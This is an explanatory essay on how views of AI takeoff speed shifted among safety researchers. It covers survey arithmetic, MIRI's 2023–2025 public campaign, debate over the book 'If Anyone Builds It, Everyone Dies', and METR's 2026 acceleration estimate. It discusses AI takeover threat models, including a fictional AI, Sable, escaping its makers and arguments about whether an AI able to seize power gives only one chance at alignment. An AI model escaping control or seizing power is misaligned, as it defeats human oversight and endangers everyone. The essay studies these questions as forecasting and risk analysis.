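| AI Impacts | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 2,778 in 2023 (about 14%) | Partly |
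| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) | Only as part of one scenario |
| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | No |
| McLean | 2023–2024 | 17 interviews | In some interviews |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 of 182 (14%) | Asked about the expected path |

None of them questioned the same people again in later years. The poll of 35 readers after the 2021 debate did compare their views of takeoff at two points, but only just before and just after they read a transcript.

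### How a growing field changes its average view

An invented example shows why it matters to follow the same people over time. Suppose a field has 40 researchers in 2017, and 20 of them expect a fast takeoff. By 2021 another 120 have joined, of whom 12 expect a fast takeoff. If none of the original 40 have changed their minds, 32 of the 160 researchers now expect a fast takeoff, and the share has fallen from 50 to 20 percent.

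If Christiano's essay had also persuaded half of the original 20, the total would be 22 out of 160, or about 14 percent. Persuading half of the believers reduces the share by only another six points, because the veterans now make up just a quarter of the field:

share in the field = ¼ × share among veterans + ¾ × share among newcomers

Even if every veteran had abandoned the fast view, the share of the field holding it would have fallen only 12.5 points more than it did through turnover alone. Because the field has quadrupled in size, newcomers' views affect that share most, however good the arguments that veterans heard.

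Someone who ran a survey in 2021 would not know how many newcomers held the fast view, so a result of 20 percent could have arisen in several ways:

| | Nobody persuaded | Ten veterans persuaded | Ten veterans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans with the fast view | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 10 of 30 |
| Newcomers with the fast view | 12 of 120 | 22 of 120 | 20 of 120 |
| Whole field | 32 of 160 | 32 of 160 | 30 of 150 |
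| Share | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Asking respondents when they joined the field would help separate the first case from the other two. But a survey with a typical response rate could hardly distinguish 10 of 40 veterans from 10 of 30. Researchers would need to know who was in the field in 2017 and what they did afterward. Survey responses alone would not show whether someone had left the field or just stopped answering.

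Turnover also doesn't explain why newcomers would have held the fast view less often than veterans did. If they had held it equally often, the share would have stayed at 50 percent however many people joined. Newcomers may have read both sides and found Christiano more convincing, or they may have read only one side, as the commenter who wrote of winning "by default" suspected.

Suppose that 30 percent of newcomers who read a full case for each side come to expect a fast takeoff, compared with 5 percent of those who read only the case for a slow one. If a fifth of the 120 newcomers read both, about 12 will expect a fast takeoff, as in the first example. If all of them had read both, 36 would expect one, and the share of the whole field expecting one would be 35 percent instead of 20. Of the 30-point fall, 15 points would then be due to newcomers not having read a full case for fast takeoff,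 and the other 15 to newcomers who would have favored slow takeoff anyway. A survey could estimate the real proportions by asking newcomers what they had read before they formed a view.

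## MIRI's return to public argument since 2023

MIRI's return to public argument in 2023 was a rough test of whether the fast-takeoff view had faded because its supporters were quiet. If so, the view should have become more common again once they spoke up, though no survey can show what newcomers would have believed if MIRI had kept arguing for it. The supporters' new arguments should also show whether they had changed their minds in the meantime.

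### The new strategy

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published its first strategy update in three years. MIRI had spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better research plans, giving modest support to its older projects, and talking with others working on the dangers of AI. In 2023 it decided to put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and hoped to make this more likely by explaining its views to a wide audience.

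MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found the public more receptive than it expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

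Until then MIRI had mostly addressed people who might do technical work. It now wanted to reach policymakers and anyone who might influence them, including the general public. So when MIRI started speaking publicly again, it spoke largely to people who had never taken part in the argument about takeoff. Bourgon's summary of the main points MIRI had tried to make in 2021 and 2022 doesn't mention takeoff speed. He reported that MIRI researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI, but gave no similar figure for how abrupt the transition would be.

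One colleague added a dissent to the update because they thought MIRI's real advantage was in research, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it soon reached eighth in nonfiction on Apple Books, and second in Britain. It got attention as far away as New Zealand, where McLauchlan reviewed it in *Book of the Day* for the magazine *The Listener*.

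Sales and reviews measure attention rather than agreement. In *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier described MIRI as increasingly isolated within the field that Yudkowsky had founded. She thought most people working on AI safety expected future systems to resemble existing ones enough for today's research to be useful, and were generally much less convinced than MIRI that one AI would rapidly improve itself until it could defeat everyone else. Collier was a critic giving her own impression, and she did not survey researchers. But if she was right, two years of public argument had made MIRI's pessimism famous without bringing most safety researchers back to its view of takeoff.

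### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares gave fast takeoff two sentences in their introduction and never defended it, although she thought their argument depended on it. They wrote that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Collier took this to assume that existing AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it had already spent years there. Responding to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff.

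Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, made a similar criticism in a short review on Twitter. The LessWrong post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects his remarks and those of several other critics. MacAskill thought large, sudden leaps now looked unlikely, although AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence "in months or years". He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period in between, when people could align an AI slightly below the human level, then use it to help align a slightly better one, and so on.

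Max Harms of MIRI replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He went through the forecaster Peter Wildeford's list of the book's main points and asked which of them needed an intelligence explosion. The table below uses the same list but covers takeoff speed more generally.

| Step in the argument | Does it depend on takeoff speed? |
|---|---|
| AI will eventually far surpass people | No |
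| Nobody knows how to give an AI the values they want | Not today, but a slow takeoff leaves more time to learn |
| Training an AI to be competent also gives it unintended goals | No, but a slow takeoff gives developers more chances to notice them |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power | No |
| People get only one chance to align an AI that could take over | Disputed |
| Superintelligence built with foreseeable methods will almost certainly kill everyone | Yes, if people could learn enough from weaker systems |
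| Governments should halt the race now | Partly, since a slow takeoff might leave time to halt it later |
| Governments should at least prepare to halt it | No, but a fast takeoff makes it more urgent |

Harms thought that the first four steps held at any speed, and accepted that people might learn to align AI if progress was slow enough. Most of the disagreement is about the claim that people get only one chance. This can mean that nobody gets a second try after an AI has taken over, which is true however long the takeoff lasts. It can also mean that nobody can learn enough from weaker systems beforehand. MacAskill quoted Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often moved between these two claims.

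Harms compared the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers have learned a lot from building many spacecraft, but they may still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Rob Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagined a ruler who feels safe because his general gets only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, it will eventually be large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's behavior before then does not reliably predict what he will do.

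Bensinger's comparison shows that gradual growth doesn't remove the danger point, but the extra time could still help. A ruler who had watched the general for years might have learned to distrust him or armed a rival. Harms and Bensinger both said that MIRI considered current alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant.

An example with invented numbers shows when the extra time would help. Suppose an AI design starts with 20 dangerous faults, and in each new generation developers repair 30 percent of the remaining faults they can see. If they can see them all, about 10 will remain after two generations and fewer than one after ten, so a slow takeoff that allows ten generations is far safer than a fast one that allows two. But if half of the faults stay hidden until an AI is able to take over, about 15 will remain after two generations and 10 after ten, which still leaves plenty of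 ways for the slower takeoff to fail.

The case for near-certain catastrophe therefore requires either a sudden jump or a large share of problems that never appear in weaker systems. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2022 that about half of the problems would stay hidden until then. After the book came out, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pressed him on whether people would have found these problems in weaker models if they had looked harder. Shlegeris also complained that the book's defenders kept switching between what they expected to happen and what they thought would happen even if progress were gradual.

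Collier narrowed her criticism in the comments under Harms's post. She withdrew the claim that the argument needed an intelligence explosion, but still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. She doubted that any fixed level of intelligence would let an AI take over the world, because success would also depend on how people and other AIs responded. She also thought some steps might be slow for any mind, since biologists had told her that the bioengineering MIRI described would take many rounds of real-world experiments.

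She added that she was not predicting a good outcome. She thought gradual progress was a strong reason to believe people *might* be fine, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had to rule this out because they claimed everyone would definitely die. Harms agreed that they had not shown that everyone would certainly die, and said he hoped the book would persuade readers that superintelligence was extremely dangerous. Shlegeris (2025) made a similar distinction in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with techniques like today's, but objected when Yudkowsky and Soares dropped that condition.

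### What MIRI still believed about takeoff

In a story in the book, an AI called Sable escapes after its makers leave it thinking overnight for sixteen hours. Collier thought Sable woke up with completely new abilities. Bensinger called it a soft-takeoff story, since Sable gets stuck at around the human level, and said the overnight run was based on something OpenAI's o3 model had recently done on a reasoning test. In a LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*, a reader pointed out that Sable considers making itself smarter but decides against it because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

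Yudkowsky and Soares had written the story partly to show that their argument worked without an intelligence explosion, but some experienced readers, including Collier, missed this. Scott Alexander, who recommended the book, believed they imagined a single AI going "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". He had argued with them about this before and still didn't understand why they thought so.

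MIRI's staff still did not share Christiano's view. Harms said that he and Yudkowsky both thought an intelligence explosion was at least somewhat likely, and he believed Yudkowsky's default guess was still a takeoff in which the first AI seizes everything. Bensinger expected new feedback loops to make AI progress much faster. He gave two reasons to doubt that progress would stay smooth all the way to superintelligence. Trends in technology often hold for a few years until something changes, and a smooth rise in ability can still produce a sudden rise in practical power. He argued that nobody should bet on a slow takeoff, citing Christiano's own doubts and loss of the Olympiad bet.

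But Bensinger also compared a slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He said the authors had written little about AI speeding up AI research because it was far from certain and didn't change the main issue. In 2008 Yudkowsky had thought his argument would hold even if takeoff took as long as two years, and by 2025 his colleagues were defending a version meant to hold at any speed.

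MIRI's return was a poor test of whether its silence had weakened the fast-takeoff view. MIRI had resumed arguing that AI would probably kill everyone, but it gave only brief reasons to expect a fast takeoff, so even readers convinced by the book had little new reason to expect one. The 2021 debate was a better test because Yudkowsky argued about takeoff directly. The few readers who rated their views reported moving towards his position.

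### How Bensinger misread MacAskill

Bensinger's reply to MacAskill began with a misreading of the short review. He had concluded that MacAskill wanted governments to stay passive, opposed monitoring of the computing power used for AI, and didn't expect AI research by AIs to speed up progress much in the crucial period.

MacAskill answered that he believed none of this. He favored giving society the option to slow AI down, and he called massive acceleration the key challenge. His best guess was that once AI had fully automated AI research, the field would make three to five years of progress in one year. He also saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published earlier that year, had argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. MacAskill and MIRI therefore differed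 less over speed than Bensinger had thought, and MacAskill objected mainly to the idea of large, sudden jumps.

Shlegeris talked to Bensinger about the misunderstanding, and Bensinger later posted the conversation. Shlegeris had thought Bensinger's description "a ridiculous straw man" and at first suspected dishonesty or carelessness, but came to believe Bensinger was genuinely confused. Shlegeris asked how Bensinger had interpreted MacAskill's statement that the risk of a misaligned AI takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger said that it hadn't stood out and that, coming from MacAskill, whom he remembered as an optimist, it could have been a polite way to describe a one-in-10,000 risk.

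Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, but thought most readers would have understood the review as he did. Shlegeris disagreed. Several AI models he had asked also described the summary as inaccurate. He added that when critics say things will probably go well because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often mistake this for a plan that is supposed to guarantee success.

In 2019 Bensinger warned LessWrong readers not to conclude from MIRI's silence that its researchers agreed with Christiano. In 2025 he made a similar inference about MacAskill, based on what MacAskill had left out of a short review and on an old impression of his views. MacAskill, who had already published his opinions, corrected the mistake. Readers in 2019 had much less evidence of MIRI's view of takeoff than Bensinger had of MacAskill's opinions.

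### Takeoff in late 2026

The best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked for 11 weeks with access to some of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

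The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. This might mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead, which would matter for whether takeoff is local, or just that the result is sensitive to the choice of models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

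If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it multiplies the pace of progress by about 2^0.8, or 1.7. In Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement lets AI make, and the pace is multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). A multiplier of 1.7 puts *k* at about 0.4, well below the threshold of 1. This is only an illustration, because METR measured benchmark scores rather than counting improvements, but it shows that both sides can accept METR's figure. They disagree about how long *k* will take to rise from 0.4 to 1, and how much of the world will have changed by then.

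Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the member who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at almost every task before 2028. METR's finding was the group's main reason for changing its forecasts, so the new forecasts are not independent support for that finding.

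Christiano's forecasts had become alarming too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. A takeover that soon would come before world output had doubled over four years, so it would fail his 2018 test for a slow takeoff even if AI had improved smoothly until then. He and Yudkowsky could now agree that very little time was left and still disagree about whether AI would improve in sudden jumps.

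The table below separates evidence that fits both views from evidence that would help decide between them. Only the first two rows describe things that have already happened.

| Evidence | What it suggests about takeoff |
|---|---|
| AI roughly doubles the pace of research before it can do research alone | Fits both views, but Christiano's predicted it more clearly |
| Forecasters expect AI to replace the best researchers in 2027 | Fits both views, since it is about when takeoff starts |
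| The speed-up grows from 2 to 10 over a year or more, at several companies | Favors gradual progress |
| A new design overtakes all earlier systems within weeks | Favors a sudden jump |
| World output grows several times faster before any AI could take over | Favors Christiano |
| World output stays on trend until an AI takes over | Favors Yudkowsky, though slow adoption could also explain the normal growth |

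Seeing whether safety methods still work on AIs that are able to take over would provide evidence about MIRI's claim that people get only one chance, but not about takeoff speed, because the methods could fail after a takeoff of two weeks or ten years.

None of this can explain why opinion moved after 2018. If a researcher assumed continuous takeoff in 2019 because no model predicted anything else, that was the reason whether or not takeoff turns out to be fast. Good arguments can persuade people of a false conclusion, and people can adopt a true one because nobody around them is arguing against it.

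The AI Futures Project's forecasts document a change of mind and its cause, the kind of record that is missing for the years after 2018. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. Three months later, they and three colleagues published much earlier dates and named the report that had persuaded them.
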